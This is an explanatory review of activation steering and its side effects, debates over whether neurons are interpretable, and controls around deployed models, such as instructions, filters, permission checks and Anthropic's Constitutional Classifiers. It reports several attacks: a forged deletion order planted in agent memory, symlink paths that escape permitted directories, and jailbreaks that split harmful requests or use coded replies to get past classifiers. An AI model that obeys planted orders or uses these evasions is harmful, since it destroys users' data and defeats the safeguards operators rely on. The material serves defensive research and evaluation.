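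Vu and Nguyen point out that once you account for rescaling, addition is also a rotation, but in a plane that depends on the activation. Addition can turn the activation by less than 180 degrees, and removing a feature entirely turns it to exactly 90 degrees from the feature. Rotating in a fixed plane allows any angle. It also avoids having to tune α separately for each layer, which is awkward because activations grow much longer as they pass through the model.

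To test it on refusal, they calculated a difference-of-means direction from 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions at two points in every layer, and kept the direction most similar to the others. They then asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a hoax website designed to cause panic. The model refused when steered to 20 degrees. At 100 degrees, it offered to describe such a site as a fictional example, and at 200 degrees it began to write one. At 300 degrees, it called the request unethical and proposed a site about spotting misinformation.

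Rotation also has drawbacks. In the table, it erased the second entry, so it damages any feature along the plane's other axis. It also can't raise the first entry above 5, the activation's original length in the plane, so it may be too weak when that length is small. Rotation still changes features that overlap with the plane, and later layers still transform the result. Vu and Nguyen report minimal loss of general ability across models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but they tested this on shortened versions of six benchmarks with 100 questions each, which is too few to detect a small loss reliably.

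*Activation capping* limits the edit in a different way. It leaves an activation alone unless its reading along a chosen direction goes outside a set range, and then moves it only as far as the limit. With a lower limit of τ, the rule is

x ← x + max(0, τ − v · x)v

If τ is 20, a token with a reading of 12 gets a push of 8, and a token with a reading of 25 gets none. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Christina Lu and colleagues used capping to keep models close to their usual assistant character. They reported that it roughly halved harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks without lowering scores on capability benchmarks. Capping suits behaviours that have a healthy normal range. It is less useful for producing behaviour the model doesn't normally show, because the aim is then to leave that range.

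### Edits that stay in the cache

Steering software usually edits the activations at every token. *PRISM*, for instance, applies the shift both while the model processes the input and while it writes the response. Editing one token also affects how the model processes later ones. For each token, every attention block calculates a key and a value, which the model uses to find and read information from that token when it processes later ones. The software stores keys and values in a *key–value cache* to avoid recalculating them. If the operator steers the residual stream after layer 20 of a 32-layer model, the cache will hold keys and values that the last 12 layers calculated from edited activations.

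Setting the steering strength α to zero restores the original model, but earlier steering still affects an ongoing conversation. After a steered answer of 500 tokens, the cache still holds altered keys and values for all 500, and the model uses them to generate the next answer. If steering stays on, it affects each new token both directly and through attention to earlier steered tokens. The total effect can grow as the conversation gets longer, even at constant α, so a strength that works well for one answer may be too high by the tenth.

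Recalculating the cache from the text with steering switched off removes the hidden traces, but requires processing the whole conversation again. The steered words remain in the text, and the model will still respond to them. *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026) instead moves the edit from the residual stream into the attention blocks, where it imitates a system prompt's contribution, and varies its strength from token to token. The paper reports better coherence over long conversations than with ordinary steering.

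*Conditional steering* reduces the number of edits. The software first checks whether the activation matches a condition, such as a harmful request, and steers only if it does:

x ← x + αv if c · x > τ, otherwise x

Here c is a direction that detects the condition and τ is a threshold. Suppose that constant steering spoils the answers to 5% of harmless requests and that the condition wrongly triggers on 2% of harmless requests. If these errors are independent, conditional steering spoils the answers to 0.1% of harmless requests. The errors are probably related, though, because a harmless request that looks harmful is more likely to trigger the condition and to get an unnecessary refusal. Any harmful request that the condition misses goes unsteered.

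Vu and Nguyen add that conditional methods usually make the same edit as unconditional ones, so the side effects are just as bad wherever the condition is met. Their own adaptive version rotates only the activations that already align with the target feature.

### Are the representations really entangled?

Much of this assumes that models mix their concepts together. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly don't. His essay is about neurons, the hidden units of an MLP. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result back to the stream. Neurons had seemed *polysemantic*, meaning that a single neuron responded to unrelated things, and this was a large part of the case for using SAEs instead.

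The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version's. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated ones.

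The evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that examined each neuron's positive and negative activations ("poles") separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees this as natural growth from a single concept, but a stricter judge could count several concepts.

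Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still call some neurons genuinely polysemantic, and the neuron descriptions work best for strong activations.

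A neuron that activates on unrelated inputs may still have a consistent effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activated for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promoted the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

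Some OpenAI staff called the essay historic, but interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions on his blog, thezvi, considered it good work that some people had overhyped. He noted that the apparent jump from 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023 to 90% compares different models, since the 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, which is much older. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since looked at 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and thinks about 70% have one main meaning. That is still a large increase, though the tools for interpreting neurons have also changed.

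Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also worried that studying neurons one at a time could miss what they do in combination. This second concern matters more for control, because one neuron is unlikely to produce sycophancy or deception by itself.

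inneratom-ai, a little-known group, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, allowing every model up to 2.9% extra loss (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group also found that the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, once the count includes a part of the network that Goodfire had left untouched. These results suggest that anyone tracing a behaviour through a large model will have many neurons to consider, though they don't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job.

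Clean neurons would help with some causes of steering's side effects but not others. An operator could use a neuron's output vector as the steering vector without needing contrast data, so the vector couldn't pick up features that merely correlate with the target behaviour in that data. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neuron output vectors steer about as well as trained methods. An operator could also amplify a neuron only where it is already active, which would make the steering conditional without a separate rule for when to apply it.

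Even if each MLP neuron had a single function, the neurons' outputs would still overlap in the residual stream, where steering usually takes place. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 MLP neurons writing to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 108 output vectors per dimension, and at most 4,096 of them can all be at right angles to one another. Later layers then transform whatever is added to the stream.

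Pushing a neuron far beyond its usual range is also risky. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed the output of every neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. It said it was a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up. The paper started each test with a push 1.25 times the length of a typical activation vector and, if the reply was incoherent, tried weaker pushes up to three times. The total number of retries implies that at least 38% of first attempts produced incoherent text. The experiment used a single question, and a language model labelled the replies.

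## How large are the side effects, and can they be predicted?

Steering one behaviour typically shifts a third to a half of the other behaviours researchers measure, mostly by small amounts. The loss of general ability depends much more on steering strength. Accuracy can hold steady at moderate strengths but fall by half at high strengths. Researchers can partly predict which way a behaviour will shift, but are worse at predicting which behaviours will shift most.

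### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

Most steering experiments check a few side effects chosen in advance. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected all the others in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their list included showing initiative, using analogies, expressing empathy and refusing borderline requests.

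For each of 67 behaviours, the researchers built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at every token, at one layer near the middle of the model. They tested each vector at five strengths, from negative to positive, across the widest range in which the model still wrote fluent text. The 96 test prompts included vague requests, coding problems, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions. The model wrote four responses to each prompt at each strength, which gave 20 responses per prompt for each vector and about 128,000 per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

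The results form a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour i and a column for each measured behaviour j. To fill in an entry, the team fitted a straight line to the ratings of j against the steering strength for i, separately for each prompt, and averaged the slopes. Multiplying the average slope Mᵢⱼ by the width wᵢ of the range of strengths gives the total change in rating:

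Δᵢⱼ = wᵢ × Mᵢⱼ

If the strength runs from −0.02 to +0.02 and the slope is 5 points per unit, the rating changes by 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that reliably steered their own behaviour | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Tested pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
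| Significant side effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

The median of 0.20–0.25 points overstates the side effect an operator would usually see, because it measures the change from the strongest push against a behaviour to the strongest push towards it and excludes pairs of behaviours with no significant effect. If the effect is linear, steering an unsteered model in one direction would produce about half that change. Some side effects were much larger than the median. In Gemma 3 4B, steering the model towards clearer explanations of its policies raised its rating for initiative by 1.09 points. Steering initiative in the same model affected 36 other behaviours, whereas steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

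All of these sizes depend on the judge model. A second judge from another model family ranked responses very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, but two language models can make the same mistake about what counts as initiative. One of the paper's authors also rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours, and the judge's ranking met the team's standard for agreement on only four: detecting harmful intent, empathy, analogies and simplicity for novices. A language model drafted the author's ratings and the author corrected them, so even they weren't fully independent of language models. The matrix is therefore better evidence that side effects are common than of their exact size, and results from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters may not be a good guide to much larger ones.

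### Fuller or terser answers

Many of the side effects follow one pattern. Ong and colleagues found that a single axis explained about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. The axis runs from elaboration, where the model volunteers suggestions, gives examples and builds up explanations in stages, to short, punchy answers. Steering almost anything tends to push the model some distance along this axis.

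Some of the 67 behaviours overlap by definition, but that can't account for the 64%, because the largest pattern in the ratings of unsteered responses explained only 9–10% of the variance. The axis also remained when the team removed the part of each rating that response length predicted, so it doesn't depend on the judge rating long answers higher on everything.

Operators can use this, because fuller or terser answers are easy to spot. But correcting for them would still leave many side effects in place. For 43–50% of the significant side effects, depending on the model, most of the effect lay outside the main axis. Measured in squared size, more than half of the total effect on four core safety behaviours also lay outside this axis in the two Gemma models, while in Qwen2.5-7B the axis accounted for about 60% of the total.

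### The cost to ability

Ratings of style don't measure whether a steered model still answers correctly. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested this with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a plain request such as "be funny" into an edit of several SAE latents. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds latents that distinguish them, and calculates a value for each.

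The team wrote 14 such requests and applied each to 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and asked both to reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated each response on its coherence and on how well it showed the requested behaviour.

| Model and method | Behaviour (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
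| 8B, no intervention | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64% |
| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 53% |
| 70B, no intervention | 3.09 | 4.9 | 86% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.9 | 87% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting did, but accuracy was 20 points lower on the smaller model and 13 points lower on the larger one. The damage varied widely between requests. On the 8B model, accuracy was 61% when Auto Steer made the answers concise and 25% when it made them "educational", the same as guessing among four options. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response without a properly marked answer as wrong, so some of the loss reflects broken formatting rather than lost knowledge, though both are failures for an operator whose software has to read the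 answer.

Sprejer's earlier pilot, *Mind the Coherence Gap*, includes an example of low coherence. When asked for a story about a magical forest, a model steered by Auto Steer to be more creative began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas". On the 70B model, asking a language model to pick three latents from a list of ten produced better behaviour and coherence than Auto Steer did, so the choice of latents may explain part of the loss of coherence. The pilot dates from January 2025, and Goodfire has since updated its software.

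Prompting looks better in the table partly because it had so little effect, raising the 70B model's behaviour score by only 0.02 points. Some requests left little room for improvement, since answers to academic questions already scored 4.9 for professionalism. For the rest, a more carefully written prompt might have done better, as it did in AxBench, where another language model wrote the instructions. The experiment therefore mostly compares a strong intervention that has side effects with a weak one that doesn't.

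### Is one strength a fair test?

Sprejer and colleagues used the strength that Auto Steer chose by default. This fairly tests what a customer would get without adjusting the product, but not steering in general, because a weaker edit might have matched prompting's modest effect on behaviour without losing much accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the default may have been too strong for the smaller model in particular. Settling the question would require measuring both accuracy and behaviour at many strengths.

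Two studies from 2024 show parts of such a curve. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that would make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They collected the latents that were active in a single refusal, clamped each in turn, and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently. The table compares clamping that latent at two values with using a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the refusal rates come from the Wild Guard benchmark.

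| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 made the model refuse another 5% of harmful requests, but also another 28% of harmless ones, and lowered its MMLU score by a further 23 points. Testing only one of these settings would have been misleading about the other. Even at a clamp of 10, which O'Brien and colleagues picked as the best balance, the model scored 10 points lower on MMLU and 12 points lower on GSM8K than it did without the clamp.

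The prompt compares better here than it did for Auto Steer. It refused far fewer harmful requests on Wild Guard than the clamped latent did, but it had almost no effect on the model's abilities. It was also slightly more effective against multi-turn jailbreaks, which succeeded 29% of the time with the prompt, 33% with the latent clamped at 12, and 56% with neither.

The loss of ability in Phi-3 Mini isn't due to reconstruction error, because the software added the error back after each edit. The model answered test questions incorrectly rather than refusing them. The team found no refusals among its benchmark answers, and on MMLU it chose option C much more often than the others. Clamping a latent for Western philosophy could lower the scores even more, so the damage isn't specific to safety. In one answer, the philosophy-steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant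 Ninja Turtles. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a refusal latent involved the same trade-off, with MMLU accuracy falling from 68% to 59%. The SAE for Phi-3 Mini was small, with 24,576 latents, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the narrower latents of a larger SAE might allow more precise steering.

The other 2024 study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. For every latent, MMLU accuracy held up well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

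Steering within that range, −5 to 5, preserved the model's knowledge but still had side effects on its other behaviours. Increasing a latent for discussions of gender bias raised the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. A latent for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, whereas the latent for concerns about immigration raised it by only 3.9 points. Neither the effect on age bias nor the effect of the abortion latent on immigration answers was apparent from the texts that activated the latents. In limited tests on the same political topics, prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of steering.

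Anthropic also found a more useful latent, one for considering multiple perspectives. Steering it to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and age bias by 17%, without lowering accuracy on the bias test. But a bias score can also fall because steering suppresses unrelated outputs. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 follow-up on social bias, found that this was the main effect in fine-tuned models, while in pretrained models steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended. Aggregate scores did not show the difference.

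An operator can therefore avoid much of the loss of ability by testing several strengths and choosing a moderate one. Shifts in other behaviours are harder to avoid. Ong and colleagues kept their vectors within a range that produced fluent text and still found 22 to 33 side effects per vector.

### Why similar directions don't predict side effects

The cosine between a steering vector and the direction for another behaviour takes little compute to calculate, but its sign can't always predict the sign of the side effect. Cosine is symmetric, so it gives the same forecast whichever of the two behaviours the operator steers, while the actual effects can have opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough, so one of the two forecasts must be wrong. Among pairs of behaviours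 that significantly affected each other, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. Retests confirmed all 39 such pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 89 of the 90 with enough data in Gemma 3 12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Most of cosine's failure to predict side effects must have causes other than its symmetry, such as the way later layers transform an edit. A symmetric measure could still be right on 87–91% of these pairs if it got every same-sign pair right, and one direction of every opposite-sign pair. Cosine does much worse. On behaviours held out from the fit, it explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%.

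Steering for a harmless aim can weaken a model's refusals. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that steering consistently failed to preserve related safeguards on unfamiliar kinds of input, even when the model largely kept its general abilities. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation, in any of their three models, between a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. A low cosine is therefore no evidence that a vector is safe, which matters most where operators use cosine as a safety check.

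### Forecasting with a map of the later layers

Ong and colleagues' alternative takes later layers into account without steering the model. It has three steps:

1. Collect ordinary, unsteered responses (1,288 to 2,039 per model), record the activations at the layer to be steered and at another layer four or five layers later, and have the judge rate every response.
2. Train a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour that predicts the judge's rating from the activation at the later layer.
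3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at the later layer from the one at the earlier layer.

If steering adds vᵢ at the earlier layer, Wvᵢ is the predicted change at the later one, and its dot product with the probe gives the forecast:

predicted effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

This forecast can be asymmetric because it uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other. Suppose v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), the probes point the same way as the vectors, and the intervening layers, W, turn (a, b) into (a − 0.3b, b + 0.5a). Steering A gives Wv_A = (1, 0.5), so the forecast for B is +0.5. Steering B gives Wv_B = (−0.3, 1), so the forecast for A is −0.3.

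The team tested the method on behaviours whose measured side effects the method had not used, and included only target behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% of the time in Gemma 3 4B, 78% in Gemma 3 12B and 71% in Qwen2.5-7B. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50–58% of the time.

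Plain cosine did almost as well on this test. It got the direction right for 66%, 75% and 67% of the effects it flagged, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. The results therefore support the paper's claim to outperform simple baselines on direction when the baseline is guessing, but not when it is cosine. The map did rank each vector's side effects better, with average correlations of 0.27–0.39 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.14–0.28 for cosine. It also covers behaviours that have a probe but no working steering vector, which cosine cannot handle.

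The map misses large side effects more often than it gets their direction wrong. The tenth of side effects it flagged included only 18–23% of the largest tenth, but when it did flag a large effect, it got the direction right at least 90% of the time. Picking the behaviours that usually shifted most when other behaviours were steered predicts the largest shifts better, even though it ignores the vector. Of five behaviours chosen this way for each vector, 42–54% were among the most affected, compared with 25–34% of those chosen by the map. Some behaviours are easier to disturb than others, but identifying them requires a cross-effect matrix for the model, which the map was meant to make unnecessary.

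The forecast saves more work when an operator wants to check more vectors. Measuring all the side effects of one vector takes 96 × 20 = 1,920 steered responses, and the forecast needs about as many unsteered ones. For a single vector, direct measurement takes little more work and is much more accurate. The forecast is more useful for narrowing down dozens of candidates, because it can use the same unsteered responses for all of them.

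### Predicting the side effects of SAE latents

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to use statistics that take little compute to identify which SAE latents steer cleanly. He tested 300 latents in each of four models by adding each latent's decoder direction at the last token of many short texts, and scored two properties.

*Stability* is how consistently the latent changes the logits. If Δℓ is the change in the logits for one text and m is the average change over all the texts, then

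stability = mean of |cos(Δℓ, m)|

Duan measured an edit's *collateral spread* by counting the latents in a later layer's SAE whose activations changed by more than 0.05, then dividing that count by the average size of the change in the logits. Without the division, editing a latent with a strong effect would look worse for that reason alone.

The predictors included how often a latent is active, which other latents are active with it, how strongly its direction feeds into the logits, and how closely its decoder direction aligns with its nearest neighbours. In all four models, a regression on these statistics predicted stability and spread better than the latent's frequency or activation strength alone did.

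Duan then used the regression to sort new latents into "clean" and "messy" groups and steered with both groups on new texts. The table shows each model's strongest single predictor, with its rank correlation, and the results of this test.

| Model and SAE type | Strongest predictor | Stability, clean and messy | Spread, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ReLU | Crowding (0.47 with spread) | 0.61 and 0.54 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
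| Pythia-70M, ReLU | Effect on logits (0.39 with spread) | 0.88 and 0.80 | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU | Length of encoder direction (0.35 with stability) | No significant difference | 0.43 and 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TopK | Effect on logits (0.46 with spread) | No significant difference | 0.21 and 0.28 |

The clean group did better on both measures only in GPT-2 small. In the two larger models, stability was around 0.2 in both groups, so a typical change in the logits was nearly at right angles to the average change. That fits Hoang and colleagues' finding that few latents in Gemma 2 2B push the output in a consistent direction.

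Duan links the different predictors to differences between the SAEs. Decoder directions were most crowded in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, where crowding helped predict side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, they were much less crowded, but more latents tended to be active together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the latents differed most in how strongly they fed into the logits, so that statistic could better distinguish between them. The explanation is plausible, but four cases can't establish it, especially as both the model and the SAE change from one case to the next. When Duan kept the Llama model but used an SAE four times as wide, the regression still predicted side effects, but the sorting test showed a benefit in stability instead of spread.

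Khan and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours need less force to steer. In GPT-2 small, these crowded latents disturbed more of the later layer's latents, so the easiest latents to steer may also be the least precise. The results from Gemma 2 2B support this less, because crowding was not the best predictor of disturbance in that model.

For every new SAE, an operator would have to steer with a few hundred latents and measure their side effects to fit the regression. The operator could then predict the side effects of the remaining latents from the statistics, which can be computed without steering.

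The edits in these tests were also very small. Duan steered in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where activations have a typical length of about 149. Adding a direction of length one at his standard strength of 1 would change such an activation by less than 1% of its length, while the attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude on Llama needed a change of about half the activation's length. In GPT-2 small, doubling the strength to 2 weakened the clean group's advantage in spread, although its advantage in stability remained. Duan also counted disturbed latents rather than changes in behaviour, so it remains untested whether steering with a latent that looks clean by his measures would leave a model's accuracy or refusals intact.

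## Are controls placed around the model more practical for deployed systems?

For most organisations that deploy language models, controls around the model are the more practical choice, and often the only one available. Instructions, text filters and permission checks work without access to the model's weights, and an operator can keep them when the model changes. But all of them fail in known ways. Anthropic and Google now also use probes, which read the model's activations, while other software decides how to act on the results.

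### One request through a deployed system

In one hypothetical case, an assistant can read and delete files in an employee's project folder. The employee asks it to remove duplicate notes, but an outsider has planted a note disguised as an order from the workspace manager to delete everything. The server adds its standing instructions to the request, runs an input filter, passes the text to the model, runs an output filter on the reply, checks any tool call against a list of permissions, and writes a log.

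| Control | What it receives | What it can stop | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Nothing (they join the model's input) | Behaviour that the model can avoid when told to | Extra tokens in every request | Other text in the input competes with them |
| Input filter | The request and any attached text | Harmful requests, before the model answers | A second model reads every request | Misses disguised requests and blocks some harmless ones |
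| Output filter | The reply, sometimes with the request | Harmful text, whatever prompt produced it | A second model reads every reply | Misses coded language and acts only after the text exists |
| Permission check | The proposed tool call | Actions outside set limits | Little computation, but someone has to set the limits | Allows harmful actions inside the limits |
| Log | Whatever passes through the server | Nothing at the time | Storage and privacy | Omits something important, or nobody reads it |

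Added instructions are the simplest control to implement, but they are easy to undermine because the model receives the server's instructions, the employee's request and the planted note as one sequence of tokens. Markers indicate where each part came from, but the note's claim to authority is only text that the model can't verify.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a similar case by putting a forged deletion order in an agent's memory next to a genuine record with instructions to preserve the files. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and didn't forbid deletion. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the delete tool in 100% of 150 trials, compared with 0%, 36% and 62% without the forged claim of authority. With a system prompt that explicitly forbade deletion and a new set of attacks, 15 models called the delete tool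 in only 1.76% of 7,500 trials. Clear instructions probably help a great deal, although the different attacks may explain part of the drop.

These rates also depend on what counts as a failure. In another 14,294 trials, the average failure rate was 1.2% when Leong counted only calls that named the protected directory, and 20% when he counted every delete call. Leong, an independent researcher, has withdrawn several claims from the paper's first version and has released no code, so the exact figures need replication.

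Filters don't depend on the model following instructions. An input filter can block a request before the model processes it, but an output filter can check a reply only after the model has written it. The operator can hold back the reply until the filter has checked all of it, which makes the user wait. The operator can also stream the reply and cut it off when the filter triggers, but by then the user has read the beginning.

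Filters also refuse some harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 50 of them harmful, and its filter catches all 50 but wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It will refuse about 1,050 requests, 95% of them harmless. A second filter can add to the false refusals, and it helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, 1% will get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% will when they miss the same attacks.

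A permission check examines an agent's actions rather than the text it writes. In Leong's version, the agent needs a signed token that names the directory where it may delete files, and separate software compares each call with the token before running it. In 1,350 sandbox trials, the software rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and the agent deleted nothing outside a token's scope despite 83 attempts. In 34 of those attempts, the path looked permitted but led outside the directory through a symbolic link, so checking only the text of the path would have let them through.

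Leong's checks follow fixed rules, so these trials confirm that the code works but don't measure how well it would resist a skilled attacker. The checks also can't assess whether a permitted action is a good idea. In 31 of 42 trials, an intermediary with a valid token got the agent to delete files inside the permitted directory. In the example, limiting the delete permission to the three named duplicates, instead of the whole project folder, would protect the other files.

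### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of the filters on its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The list permitted explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model generated requests and replies for each category, and the team varied them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned one classifier for requests and another for replies. The reply classifier estimates at every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, so it can stop a reply partway through.

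The best-known results come from two versions of the classifiers. Red-teamers paid by Anthropic spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype. None got answers to all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

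One apparently successful attack on the prototype exploited a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a domain.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor designed to counter two kinds of attack. One got past the input classifier by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. The other had the model reply in coded language, which got past the output classifier because it looked harmless without the request. Disguises like these can make the model's answers worse. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference suggests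 that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The team's first remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the request. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so the team put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final system, a linear probe on Claude's activations picks them out instead. In the table, an attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

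| System | Compute, relative to the earlier pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large. The evidence that the final system is also the most secure is weaker, because the red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the bounty terms and questions changed between tests. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing, but experts outside the bounty programme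 found some for the two-classifier version, using considerable effort and automated tools.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the software combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in December 2025, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because most of them only add some computation.

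The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations Claude has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion. The probe was also less likely than another text classifier to make the same errors as the Haiku classifier. On a set of past jailbreak attempts, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than two text classifiers did. On its own, though, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

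Training a probe to raise the alarm at the right moment is difficult, because the label applies to the whole exchange and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. The team averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens to get a smoothed score zₜ at each position t, and weights the loss at that position by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) ÷ (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

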